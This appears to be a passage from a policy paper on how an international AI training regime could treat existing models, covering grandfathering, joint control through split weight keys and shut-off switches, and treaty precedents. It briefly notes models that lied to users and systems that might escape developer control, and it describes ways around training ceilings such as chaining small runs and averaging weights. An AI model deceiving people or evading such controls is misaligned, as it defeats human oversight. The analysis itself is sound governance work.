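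If the agreement had taken effect the following month, gpt-oss-120B would have been an old model. A company serving it to thousands of customers would need more than 16 chips, which it would have to run at a monitored site, but somebody with one chip in an office could run the same model without telling anyone. OpenAI could stop offering the weights and hosting services could delete them, but neither could remove copies people already have. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can prevent the use of openly released weights, and aim instead to prevent large changes to them.

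For gpt-oss-120B, the ceiling of 10²³ FLOP on further training is 2% of the original computation. Under the draft's assumptions, 16 H100s, the largest cluster that would escape monitoring, would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP, above which training needs approval, and 73 days to reach 10²³, above which it is banned. The draft makes such a run illegal, but the regime would have to rely on informants, sales records or intelligence agencies to discover it. The draft's claim that a regime can prevent large modifications is much stronger for runs of 10²⁴ FLOP or more, which would take the same cluster at least two years.

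The ceiling also applies to each run separately. Ten runs of 9 × 10²² FLOP would add 9 × 10²³ to an old model, nine times the ceiling. Inspectors would see each of these runs and could refuse the later ones, but nobody has to report a run below 10²² FLOP, however many came before it. A sensible inspector might treat a chain of small runs as one, but it would be safer for the text to count all the training a model has had since the cut-off date.

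A regime can attach many more duties to a closed model than to an open one. It could require A to record who uses its old model, refuse certain requests, or delete the weights in ten years, because A holds the only copies. The same duties would be useless for an open model such as gpt-oss-120B. If B's developers publish their weights and A's don't, grandfathering will restrict A's models more than B's, which makes the terms easier for B to accept and harder for A.

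### When a changed model counts as new

The MIRI draft caps further training, so it doesn't have to define when an old model becomes a new one. The European Union's AI Act needs a dividing line because a company that changes another company's model may take on a developer's legal duties.

Under European Commission guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model counts as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. If the company doesn't know the original figure, it uses a third of the EU AI Act's thresholds, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk. The new provider's duties cover only the modification, so it has to document only the data it added.

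For the original developer, however, the guidelines treat everything done to a model after the main pre-training run, before or after release, as part of the same model's lifecycle. A developer could therefore spend more on post-training than on pre-training and the result would still legally be the same model.

The table compares the Commission's test with the MIRI draft's ceiling.

| Model | Original training (FLOP) | MIRI ceiling as a share of the original | Further training that makes another company a new provider in the EU (FLOP) |
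|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3% | 1 × 10²⁴ |
| gpt-oss-120B | 5 × 10²⁴ | 2% | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 0.5% | 6.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 0.3% | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 0.02% | 1.7 × 10²⁶ |

The Commission wrote its test to decide who must do the paperwork, and it works reasonably well for that. It would be a poor limit on change in a training regime because the further training it allows grows with the compute used to train the original model. Someone with Grok 4's weights could train it further with eight times the compute used for GPT-4 before the result counted as a new model. A fixed ceiling would give every old model the same allowance, so owners of the largest models couldn't do more further training than anyone else.

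Neither test measures what the changes achieve. Post-training can improve a model a great deal with a few per cent of its original computation, and some changes involve almost no training. *Model soups* (Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) showed that averaging the weights of several fine-tuned copies of an image model can produce a better model than any single copy. Ten laboratories could each train a copy of an old model up to the ceiling and then average the weights, and it isn't obvious that the averaging would count as a training run.

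American pollution law has dealt with a similar problem for half a century. Under the Clean Air Act, new industrial plants have to meet stricter standards than old ones. An old plant counts as new if its owner spends more than half the cost of a comparable new plant on replacing its parts. It also counts as new if a physical change increases its emissions, unless the change is routine repair. From 1999 the government sued a series of power companies, arguing that what they called routine repair was rebuilding. AI developers update their models far more often than power companies rebuild boilers, so an exception for routine updates would probably cause even more disputes.

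### Europe's extra time for older models

The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. For models already on the European market by then, developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Under the Commission's guidelines, they also don't have to retrain an old model to correct something they did in the past. The guidelines let them leave gaps in their account of the training data if filling those gaps would be a disproportionate burden, provided they disclose and justify the gaps.

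These terms end on a fixed date, after which an old model has nearly the same duties as a new one. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, did not change that date. The one-third test is in the guidelines, not the Act, so the Commission can revise it without new legislation.

The amendment did change the terms for high-risk AI systems, which include software for screening job applicants. The Act exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before its rules for them apply, until someone significantly changes their design. According to National Law Review, the amendment postponed those rules to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The cut-off for the exemption moves with the starting date, so a recruitment tool that goes on sale in early 2027, which would have had to comply under the original timetable, is now exempt for as long as its design isn't significantly changed.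 Postponing the start of a training regime would likewise increase the number of systems on special terms, unless the text fixed the cut-off date separately.

### Whether an American ban would cover existing models

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Casar unveiled in September 2026, classifies systems by ability rather than age. It would permanently ban any AI that exceeds human performance at most cognitive tasks or could plan humanity's destruction or disempowerment, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* adds that nobody could develop, deploy, acquire or distribute such a system. An existing model would apparently escape the ban only if it had neither capability.

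*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an earlier summary from the sponsors, Sanders and Casar, set a lower threshold by defining superintelligence to include a system that "can easily be modified" to match human performance. Under that wording, a model could violate the ban because of what its owner might do to it later. This would directly address the danger of post-training, but someone would have to judge how easy the modification is.

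The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, or modify their own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Scher and colleagues cite several studies in which existing models lied to their users, so the ban, read literally, might cover chatbots on sale today. The sponsors don't seem to intend that. Casar told reporters that "no one is coming to take away your ChatGPT", and Tom's Guide says the bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot.

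The treatment of existing models would depend largely on the new Department of Artificial Intelligence that the bill would create. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that advanced systems would need federal approval before release, once the department had written its safety rules. The department could order a dangerous system's owner to disconnect it from the internet, change it or make it inoperative. Companies that broke the ban might have to surrender their technology for destruction. An owner would therefore keep its old model only as long as officials thought it harmless, and would get little of the certainty that a grandfathering clause usually offers.

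The bill was still in committee when Tom's Guide described it, and it will lapse in January, when the new Congress begins, unless the sponsors reintroduce it. It would bind only companies under American law, although it would require the government to seek international agreements.

An earlier bill from Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would halt the "construction or upgrading of all new AI data center projects" until Congress passes a comprehensive AI law, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. Data centres already in operation could keep running, but it is unclear from this wording whether their owners could install faster chips. The draft by Scher and colleagues is stricter on existing sites. A large data centre can stay where it is and in private hands, but under constant monitoring, while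 the owners of smaller clusters may have to move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely.

### The cut-off date in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The best-known cut-off date in arms control is 1 January 1967. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before that day. Five countries qualified: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Governments first signed the treaty in July 1968, 18 months after the cut-off, so no other country could still qualify.

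The other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA inspections of their nuclear material. In return, the treaty recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology and provided for help with it. All parties, including the five, committed to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. The five kept their weapons in the meantime and had no duty to accept inspections.

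Several non-nuclear states were unwilling to accept this division permanently, so the treaty had an initial term of 25 years. Japan signed in 1970 but ratified only in 1976. In 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely, and the non-nuclear states gave up their best chance to make its survival depend on disarmament. The promise to disarm has never had a timetable. The world's stock of warheads kept growing until 1986, when it reached about 70,000, and has since fallen to about 12,000, mainly through reductions by the United States and Russia.

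India refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, objecting to a permanent division between states that could have nuclear weapons and states that could not. Pakistan and Israel also stayed out, and North Korea joined but announced its withdrawal in 2003. All four have nuclear weapons. France and China were among the five states the treaty allowed to keep nuclear weapons, but they joined only in 1992.

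The treaty has 191 parties, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* notes that it generally gets credit for keeping the number of nuclear states down, which is impressive given its unequal terms. But the book also argues that a single superintelligence built by any state outside the agreement would be as dangerous as a mass thermonuclear exchange. By that standard, an AI regime with four capable states outside it would have failed.

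The nuclear date was also easy to apply. Other countries can detect a nuclear explosion, so no country could falsely claim later that it had tested before the date. Training a model produces no comparable public event. A regime could use a model's release instead, but it would then treat every model that a developer had kept in-house as new.

### The bargaining over Japan's battleship *Mutsu*

The naval powers of the 1920s faced an even more similar problem, because they had to decide what to do with expensive weapons that were finished, half built or only just ordered. Scher and colleagues cite the resulting Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent for setting a limit below what the parties already have.

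The American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the Washington conference on 12 November 1921 by proposing that the United States, Britain and Japan stop building battleships at once. He also named the ships that each should scrap. His list for Japan included the *Mutsu*, one of the most powerful battleships in the world, which he counted as unfinished. The Japanese delegates replied that their navy had commissioned her on 24 October, 19 days before the conference opened. She was also popular in Japan, partly because schoolchildren had reportedly donated money to build her.

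Japan kept the *Mutsu* and scrapped an older ship, the *Settsu*, instead. That gave it two battleships with 16-inch guns, the largest then in service, and the United States and Britain wanted compensation. The United States completed two more 16-inch battleships and scrapped two old ships. Britain, which had none, was allowed to build two and agreed to dispose of four older ships once they were ready. The three navies ended up with seven 16-inch battleships between them, rather than the two they would have had under Hughes's plan.

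The deal probably saved the conference. It also shows how one exception can lead to others, since every party measures its position against its rivals'. If a training regime let developer A keep a model it finished three weeks before the talks, developer B would probably ask to finish a training run, and a third developer might ask to begin one.

The final treaty fixed the total battleship tonnage of the United States, Britain and Japan in the ratio 5:5:3, with smaller shares for France and Italy. It also named the ships each navy could keep. Japan had wanted a larger share, but it accepted the lower figure partly because the United States and Britain, which kept the larger fleets, agreed in return not to build new fortifications or naval bases on most of their islands in the western Pacific.

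The treaty also limited changes to existing ships. A navy could add up to 3,000 tons to a battleship to protect it against aircraft and submarines, but generally could not increase its side armour or change its main guns. Britain and the United States disagreed for several years about whether the treaty allowed navies to raise their guns' maximum elevation, and so extend their range without replacing them. Giving an old AI model a new software tool would raise much the same question.

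Another clause allowed countries to convert unfinished hulls into aircraft carriers. Japan converted two into the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*, which both took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. In 1922, most naval officers still thought of carriers as support for battleships. Whoever writes a list of permitted changes to AI models would also have to guess which changes will matter in 20 years.

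The treaty was to run until at least the end of 1936. Japan had come to see the ratio as an insult, and in December 1934 it gave notice that it would leave. The limits lapsed two years later. Until then the navies kept to the limits on battleships but competed in building cruisers, whose numbers the treaty did not limit.

### A rush before the deadline

If old models get special terms, every developer has a reason to finish one more before the cut-off date. Governments have rushed to test nuclear weapons before similar deadlines. In August 1958, President Eisenhower announced that the United States was willing to suspend nuclear tests from 31 October. Between 12 September and 30 October, it carried out 37 tests in Nevada. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Scher and colleagues use as a precedent for their numerical limits, capped underground tests at 150 kilotons. The United States and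 the Soviet Union signed it in July 1974, but the cap applied only from 31 March 1976, and in the months before that date the United States set off several explosions well above it.

The MIRI draft's cut-off would leave developers plenty of time to rush through new training runs. The Washington treaty took 18 months to enter into force after signature, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty took 20. In 18 months, 100,000 H100s running at 40% of full speed could perform almost 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about four times the compute used to train Grok 4. The owner could keep the resulting model, which would count as an existing one.

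The obvious remedy is a date that has already passed, such as the day talks began. The Non-Proliferation Treaty used a past date. But this makes any model trained since then illegal, and its owner may have built a business on it by the time the treaty takes effect. A dispute about the battleship *Mutsu*, over a gap of 19 days, nearly caused the Washington Naval Conference to fail. A past date is therefore easiest to agree on when talks are short, or when the parties freeze new training while they negotiate.

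A freeze would also be difficult, because the parties would have to trust each other before agreeing on any inspections. But large runs take months and use so many chips that a rival might notice one, so a freeze limited to the very largest runs might be just about credible for a short time.

A developer facing a ban that might last for decades would have a lot to gain from one last run before the deadline, and could find the chips by cutting back its services to customers. The deadline might still add little, because A and B are already training as fast as they can, with nearly all the chips they can buy. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120B on 5 August 2025 and GPT-5 on 7 August, a few days too late for the European Union's extra two years, and it could surely have released both a week earlier if those terms had been worth much to it. But the European rules mostly require documents and risk assessments,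 so a developer would gain far less by beating that deadline than by finishing a run before a ban.

The quality of the last models may worry B more than their number. A developer in a hurry is likely to shorten its safety tests, and the model it produces could be the most capable one in existence for years. It might also publish the weights just before the cut-off date. Once other people have copies, no later rule can take the model out of use, so publishing is an effective way to protect a model from the regime. A clause could discourage this by giving special terms only to models released before talks began and treating later releases as violations, though it wouldn't retrieve weights already published.

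### Whether special terms entrench the leaders

The other main objection to grandfathering is that it turns a temporary lead into a legal privilege. In the United States, for example, pollution rules were lighter for old power stations than for new ones. Economists found that this encouraged owners to keep old plants running instead of replacing them.

A company with an approved model would clearly have reason to lobby to keep approval difficult, and so would its government. Critics of the companies' own proposals already suspect something similar. Westover and Sheffield used the phrase "regulatory capture" in their criticism of Amodei's plan, according to Common Dreams, though they were mainly worried about safety.

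Open weights weaken the objection somewhat. Many of the 50 to 100 models that Scher and colleagues counted are open, so B can run them and train them further within the same limits as everyone else. A's only advantage is then its closed model's lead over the best open one. That lead might still matter a great deal for cyberattacks or weapons research, where even a small one could decide the outcome.

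A regime can also require the owner to give other members something in return for keeping its model. A could have to sell every member access to its old model on equal terms, or let B's experts test it. Under past arms treaties, the non-nuclear states received help with nuclear power, and Japan received an American promise to limit fortification of Pacific bases. Such promises compensate a follower only if it can tell whether the leader is keeping them. Japan could see whether the Americans were building fortifications in the Philippines, but the non-nuclear states had no timetable for judging progress on disarmament.

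An end date would limit the entrenchment most directly, as it does in the European Union. But A would then question what it gains by joining, since it would still lose its model eventually. It might accept if it expected the model to be out of date by then. That is less likely under a strict cap, so A would value the privilege most under such a cap, which is also when B would most want it to end.

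The worked example gives a rough idea of how much the duties must achieve. Under complete exclusion, the more fearful follower accepted an exempt share of at most 0.36, while the leader wanted at least 0.40. If grandfathering replaces exclusion, and its limits on change halve the harm the follower expects from 8s to 4s, the follower accepts up to 0.57. If the duties also reduce the value of the leader's old systems to it by a tenth, or 0.8s, the leader needs a share of at least 0.48, so a deal becomes possible. If they reduce that value by a fifth, the leader needs 0.59 and there is no deal. On these numbers, grandfathering works only if its duties reduce the harm the follower expects by much more than they hurt the leader. A ceiling on further training might meet that condition if the leader mainly wants to go on serving its customers, but probably not if the leader expects most of the model's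 future value to come from further improvements.

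## Joint control of the leading developers' systems

A keeps control of a grandfathered model, so B's protection lasts only as long as A performs its duties. Joint control gives B, or a group of governments, some control of its own over the model. The idea goes back at least to 1946, when the United States proposed international ownership of atomic plants. The MIRI draft includes a limited form of joint control by giving the United States and China a veto over updates. Other proposals go further and put frontier training under a project or company that several countries own.

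### What governments can share

Control over a model consists of several separate rights, and A could share some of them while keeping the rest.

| What A shares | What A gives up | What B gains | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | part of its profits | income, but no say over the model | does nothing about a military threat |
| Ownership | profits and part of the sale value | a legal claim | courts in A's state would probably decide it |
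| Votes | sole choice over training, release and customers | a say, or a veto if its share is large enough | A's government can ignore the result |
| Shut-off switches | certainty that its data centres will keep running | a way to stop them | whoever holds the building can try to remove the switch |
| Custody of weights | the ability to run or retrain the model alone | a right to refuse to unlock it | no protection once the model is unlocked |

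To split custody, the developer encrypts the weights and divides the key, for example with a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and six determine a curve of degree five. The key is the height at which a secret curve crosses the vertical axis, and each country receives a different point elsewhere on the curve. If nine countries hold points on a curve of degree five, any six can reconstruct the key, while five who pool their points learn nothing about it, provided the calculation uses remainders after division by a large prime number. Four countries can therefore keep the model locked by withholding their points.

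This protects a stored file, but to run the model, a data centre needs the decrypted weights in its chips' memory. Whoever controls the building while the model is running may be able to copy them. With an existing model, A would also have to delete its own copies, and B could hardly be sure that none was left.

Nick Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) describes a way for countries to shut off a data centre by withholding permission. Each of M countries holds a key and regularly sends the data centre a signed message, and the chips work only while at least N messages arrive. With nine countries and N set at four, six must withhold their messages to stop the data centre. If N is nine, any one country can stop it, along with the services A already sells. A will therefore want a low N, while B will want a high one.

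### Intelsat for AGI

The philosopher William MacAskill combines most of these rights in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI. He calls his plan "Intelsat for AGI", after an international satellite organisation. By AGI, or artificial general intelligence, he means AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. He describes the note as work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong.

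The project would have nine founders. Five are the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), which already share intelligence. The other four would be the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, included because of their role in making chips. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later.

The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, meaning those that neither attack members nor train frontier models without permission. The project would sell the remaining 23% in stages to other countries, companies and individuals, but only countries would vote.

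Existing companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, would do the project's work under contract. The project would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. Half of its data centres would be in the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to shut-off switches. If the technology allows, the founding countries would each hold part of the encrypted weights, and two-thirds of them would have to agree to unlock a model.

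Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes the aim as giving other countries real influence over a small number of decisions while the United States runs the project from day to day. Ordinary decisions need a simple majority of votes, which the United States holds, so it can pass them alone and other countries cannot pass them without it. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes. These include the choice of developer, limits on a model's goals, deployment, the release of weights and changes to the treaty.

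If countries buy all the shares on sale, the United States needs another 14.7 percentage points of the vote to pass a major decision. The other founders have 15, so the nine founders together can pass one without the rest of the world, by a margin of a third of a point. If companies buy the shares instead, fewer shares carry votes and the United States has a larger percentage of the vote.

| Who buys the 23% on sale | Equity that carries votes | US share of votes | Further equity the US needs behind it for a major decision |
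|---|---|---|---|
| Countries only | 100% | 52% | 14.7% |
| Half countries, half companies | 88.5% | 58.8% | 7% |
| Companies only | 77% | 67.5% | none |

The bottom row also describes the start of the project, before it has sold any of these shares. The table assumes that the 10% for countries in good standing carries votes, which the draft treaty leaves unclear. If it doesn't, the American share is higher in every row.

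Under the draft treaty, the United States might be able to make every major decision alone, including amending the treaty. MacAskill's summary of the plan adds a second condition, that two-thirds of the founders agree. The United States would then need the support of five other founders, and any four founders could block a decision. The allies' veto depends on this condition, which the treaty text omits, probably by oversight.

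The treaty text also has no provision on models or data centres that companies already own. It requires the project's approval for training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, and oversight to check that the new model isn't gaining the ability to automate AI research. The project owns the models it develops, and the rule on location covers only the project's computing power. The treaty doesn't include the switches and split weights from MacAskill's table of proposals, which applies them to the project's systems.

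A would therefore keep its old models and its data centres. The plan puts future systems under joint control but excludes existing ones. A could also keep training models with less than 10²⁷ FLOP, a threshold about twice the compute used to train Grok 4 and more than ten times that used for most Claude models of 2026. Much of today's frontier training could continue outside the project, though the members could lower the threshold.

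The United States would benefit from shared costs, foreign talent and first claim on the best chips. MacAskill acknowledges that the plan would let the country entrench its dominance. Its allies would get some influence over a technology the Americans might otherwise develop without them, and could bargain by threatening to withhold chipmaking equipment. A company that won the contract would get very large training runs at public expense, but the project would own the results. Its competitors would lose the right to train at the frontier. A related note in the Forethought series suggests restricting only the most dangerous abilities, especially AI research, partly to win the industry's support.

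China has less reason to join. MacAskill assumes the United States would not accept it as a founder, so China could only buy shares. Even if it bought all 23%, it would not have the more than one-third of votes needed to block a major decision, and it would have to give up independent frontier training. If it stayed out and kept training, members would cut off AI-related trade with it. China already complains that the United States wants to keep it behind, and these terms would write that lower position into a treaty. MacAskill accepts that a project like his is less likely to include China than one led by the United Nations, and that excluding China could lead to racing or conflict.

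### A single laboratory or widely held companies

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a highly secure institution that would be the only one allowed to train AI above a set amount of computation. Members would ban such training everywhere else, require cloud companies to stop large training runs, and lower the limit as methods improved. Narrow systems, such as those for medical imaging, could continue.

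MAGIC would start with models about as capable as the largest then in existence, such as GPT-4, and try to make them provably safe before building anything stronger. It would need to obtain the developers' weights or train equivalent models, but the proposal doesn't explain how it would get the weights or what their owners would receive in return. The companies would lose their frontier research, and their best scientists might move to MAGIC, where they would have to sign agreements not to work on similar projects afterwards.

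Joint control treats A and B alike, which removes much of B's reason to refuse but gives A more reason to refuse. Hausenloy and colleagues name the United States and China as possible champions of the project. They also promise all members a share of the benefits, which is attractive to countries with no frontier developer, though only a few members might have access to the most sensitive research. They leave political feasibility aside, and a government that values its lead as highly as Washington does would need some other reason to sign.

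Bostrom's Open Global Investment model would instead keep the existing companies and encourage people and governments around the world to buy shares in them. There could be one leading company or several. The host government would still regulate them, but would promise not to nationalise them, tax them punitively or force foreign shareholders to sell. He thinks the present situation is already fairly close to this model, so it would need little new law and could begin at once.

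Shareholders' influence would depend on the type of share. In one of Bostrom's illustrations, Class A shares have one vote each and Class C shares have 1,000. Suppose 99% of a company's shares are Class A and 1% are Class C. A foreign government that buys a fifth of the company, all in Class A shares, gets 20% of the profits and 1.8% of the votes. Bostrom would prefer votes, as well as profits, to be widely held, but he suggests reserving the shares with more votes for founders and for countries that accept a framework for responsible AI.

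The companies would probably like this option best, since they would keep their models and data centres and could raise more capital. Bostrom notes that contract work for an international project may appeal to them less than running their own. China could invest, perhaps up to a limit of 20% for any one country. Bostrom concedes that the chance to invest is not enough to make America's rivals abandon their own projects today, though it might make those projects slightly less urgent. Dividends also do little to reassure a government that fears cyberattacks. China might be readier to close its laboratories for an intergovernmental project than for an American company, which would pay most of its taxes to the United States.

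### How the American share of Intelsat fell

When the original Intelsat began, the United States was far ahead in communications satellites. In 1962 Congress created a private company, Comsat, to develop a global system with other countries. Comsat ordered Intelsat's first satellite before the partners signed their interim agreements in August 1964. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States shared its lead mainly to compete with the Soviet Union for influence in developing countries. It also needed other countries to build ground stations, or at least allow them.

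The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) reproduces the agreements. The partners paid Comsat their share of what it had already spent on the system, with interest, and took joint ownership of the satellites. Comsat's existing contracts continued, and Comsat managed the whole system. The arrangement is a useful precedent for sharing a data centre that A has half built. But Comsat's first satellite had not yet been launched, so nobody had to value an established business.

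Comsat started with 61% of the votes. New members could take up to 17% of the total, which would have reduced Comsat's share to no less than 50.6%. Important decisions needed the largest member's votes plus at least 12.5 percentage points from other members. For some decisions, this requirement fell to 8.5 points after 60 days without agreement, which was exactly the combined vote of Canada, Japan and Australia. The United States could then go ahead without any European country, but it still needed support from other members. If the AGI treaty used this rule instead of a simple two-thirds majority, the allies would have a veto regardless of who bought the shares.

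The United States had promised to renegotiate, and the permanent terms were less favourable to it. The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971) capped each member at 40% of the votes on the board. A decision needed the support of either at least four governors holding two-thirds of the votes, or all but three governors, however many votes they held. The United States could usually block a decision, but not if nearly all the other governors supported it. The agreement took effect in 1973, and Comsat's management contract ended six years later. Shares followed each country's use of the system, and by 1996 Comsat's had fallen to 19%, according to the GAO, the US Congress's audit office.

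In the satellite agreement, the United States accepted less influence later in return for a quick deal and control of the early decisions. MacAskill's proposal copies this bargain, with interim terms that would last until five years after AGI or until 2045, whichever came first. The other satellite partners remained strong enough to renegotiate. If the early owners of AGI gained an overwhelming military or economic advantage, a promise to share control later might be worth very little.

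Members disagreed from the start about whether they could have their own satellites. *Pirates or Pioneers in Orbit?* (Schwartz 1986) recounts that European governments wanted a right to build separate systems, while the United States wanted a single global one. The negotiators of the 1964 agreements put off the question with a preamble in favour of a single system and verbal understandings among themselves. The United States weakened its position by proposing separate satellites for its own domestic traffic, and the Europeans then pressed harder for regional systems.

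The 1971 Intelsat agreement allowed members to have separate domestic and international satellite systems. A member planning a domestic system had to consult Intelsat's board about technical compatibility. For an international system, it also had to consult the assembly of members about avoiding significant economic harm to Intelsat. In both cases Intelsat could only make recommendations, and satellites used solely for national security were exempt. The United States had wanted a single system more than any other country, but in November 1984 President Reagan decided that separate international systems were in the American national interest. Regulators conditionally authorised some private ones the following year.

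Competition mainly took customers from Intelsat, but separate frontier projects would defeat the purpose of a training regime. An AI agreement would need real power to refuse them, which A might find hard to accept for its domestic or military work. Governments turned Intelsat into a private company in 2001 (GAO, *Tax Policy*, 2004). ITSO, the treaty organisation that oversees Intelsat's public-service obligations, still exists, and its *Chairman Document Combining all ToRs* (2026) discusses how it should deal with Intelsat's expected combination with another operator, SES.

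### Early investors in seabed mining

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea was meant to protect early investors in seabed mining while creating a common enterprise alongside them. It declared that the minerals of the deep seabed, which lies outside any country's jurisdiction, were the common heritage of mankind. An International Seabed Authority would license mining and have its own mining company, called the Enterprise. Each applicant would have to propose an area big enough for two mines, and the Authority would reserve half of it for the Enterprise or developing countries. Companies could also be required to sell the Enterprise their technology on commercial terms.

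Several states and groups of companies had already spent heavily on exploration. A resolution adopted with the convention let them register as "pioneer investors" if they had spent at least $30 million by the start of 1983. Developing countries had two more years to qualify. Each pioneer got the exclusive right to explore up to 150,000 square kilometres and priority over most later applicants for permission to mine. It had to give up half of its area in stages.

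The resolution listed groups that included American companies, but the United States voted against the convention in April 1982 and refused to sign it. Reagan objected to the technology sales, the limits on production and the risk that later amendments would bind the United States without its consent. He also thought the voting rules gave the country too little influence. Protecting the companies' existing investments did not address most of these objections.

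In 1994, governments agreed to change the mining rules before the convention took effect. They dropped the production limits and compulsory technology sales, required the Enterprise to begin mining through joint ventures, and guaranteed the United States a seat on the Authority's council if it joined. Germany, Britain and Japan, which had also stayed out, became members within a few years. The early investors kept their claims, which the Authority converted into exploration contracts starting in 2001.

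The United States signed the 1994 agreement after winning most of the changes it had asked for, but the Senate never approved it. In April 2025, Trump ordered officials to speed up seabed mining licences under American law, outside the Authority. The delay in American participation did limited harm because commercial mining was much further off than negotiators had expected in the 1970s. A frontier training regime that went twelve years without the United States would miss most of what it was meant to control.

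### Compensating the owners

Putting A's existing assets under joint control would mean taking something from its shareholders. The US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use, and courts usually base this on market value. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property for this purpose. A company forced to hand its weights to an international body would therefore have a good claim to compensation. Its claim would be weaker if the government only restricted further training, since owners often receive nothing when a regulation lowers the value of their property.

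The amount of compensation would be hard to settle. Suppose a model cost $2 billion to train and will earn $5 billion a year in profit for three years before better models replace it. Repaying the training cost, as Intelsat's partners did for Comsat, would give the owner $2 billion for the loss of $15 billion in future profit. If the regime stopped anyone from training a better model, the old one might earn the same profit for ten years, and the owner could ask for $50 billion. Courts in land cases generally ignore changes in value that the public project itself causes, and a similar rule here would keep the claim nearer to $15 billion.

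Members might split the cost in proportion to their equity. Under MacAskill's plan, the United States would then pay 52% of the cost of buying out its own companies, and the other investors would pay 48%. This would be one way to pay the leader to join. But it would require governments to buy assets whose value could fall quickly, and the follower would help pay for a project in which others could easily outvote it. Bostrom's proposal needs no buyout, because foreign investors buy shares at the market price and the companies keep their property.

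### Seizure by the host state

The United States would hold the most votes in MacAskill's project and host half its data centres. The other founders would have reason to fear that the United States might take over completely once the project succeeded, and MacAskill includes the switches and split weights to guard against that. For political protection, Bostrom wants influential people in the host country to own shares, so that they have a personal reason to oppose a seizure. He would also place data centres and perhaps weights abroad, where other governments could seize them in retaliation.

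These measures would make a seizure harder, but they might fail against a government willing to use force. It could copy the weights from a running model before anyone used a switch, then move them to chips that have no switch. To prevent this, the other founders would have to notice in time and, if the switch required several of them, agree quickly to use it. The United States might also refuse to let foreign leaders turn off data centres on its territory. In a milder arrangement, each founder would own some of the chips and could disable only those. That would protect the United States from foreign interference with its own share, but would leave it with a large working data centre after a dispute.

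Even if every government kept its word, a monopoly over AGI would concentrate a great deal of power. This is one of MacAskill's main doubts about whether an international project would be better than well-regulated companies. He still prefers an international project to one run by the United States alone, because the partners would insist on checks to protect themselves. Bostrom thinks a private company and its host government could check each other, although he admits that the government might take control of the company.

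Sharing secrets among more countries also creates more opportunities to steal them. Bostrom doubts that an international laboratory with staff from all over the world could protect its weights and methods. A small group of allies could protect them more easily, but it would exclude China, and the race would continue. A larger group could include China if only a few members had access to the weights, but China would hardly accept membership without access.

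### Whether a joint body should train what companies may not

Supporters of a strict cap have a more basic objection to projects such as MAGIC and Intelsat for AGI, which is that if nobody knows how to control a system above a certain level, a multinational laboratory doesn't either. Guards and encryption help prevent theft, but they may not contain a system capable of escaping its developers' control. An exception for one body also makes the cap harder to defend, because any government with an urgent military or medical project can ask for another.

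Some of the danger in training frontier AI comes from haste, which joint control could reduce. Suppose a company's training run has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and seven of those percentage points come from rushing to beat a rival. A joint body with no rivals would face a 3% chance. Two companies that each made such a run would together create a 19% chance, if the risks were independent. The joint project would be much safer than the race, but a government that considered 3% unacceptable would still want a ban.

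This reply works better for MAGIC than for MacAskill's plan, because MAGIC would stop building if it couldn't prove its models safe. MacAskill wants much larger training runs to put the project decisively ahead. He accepts that they would bring AGI sooner because the lead would give the project more freedom to pause later. Both plans need a real monopoly. If China kept training outside the project, the project's members would have much the same reason to hurry as the companies have now.

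The objection is weaker for existing models, since running them requires no dangerous new training. Governments could share control over A's existing models and data centres and still forbid the joint body from training anything more powerful. MAGIC, Intelsat for AGI and Open Global Investment all allow for building AGI eventually. The MIRI draft is closer to this narrower form of joint control because it bans the largest training runs and includes a shared veto.

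## Bringing existing systems under the rules in phases

Joint control requires A to share its models and data centres as soon as the regime begins. Under phased coverage, A keeps them to itself at first, and the parties agree in advance when each duty will start. This gives A time to adapt, but B has to decide whether to believe A's promise to comply later.

### What a schedule can stagger

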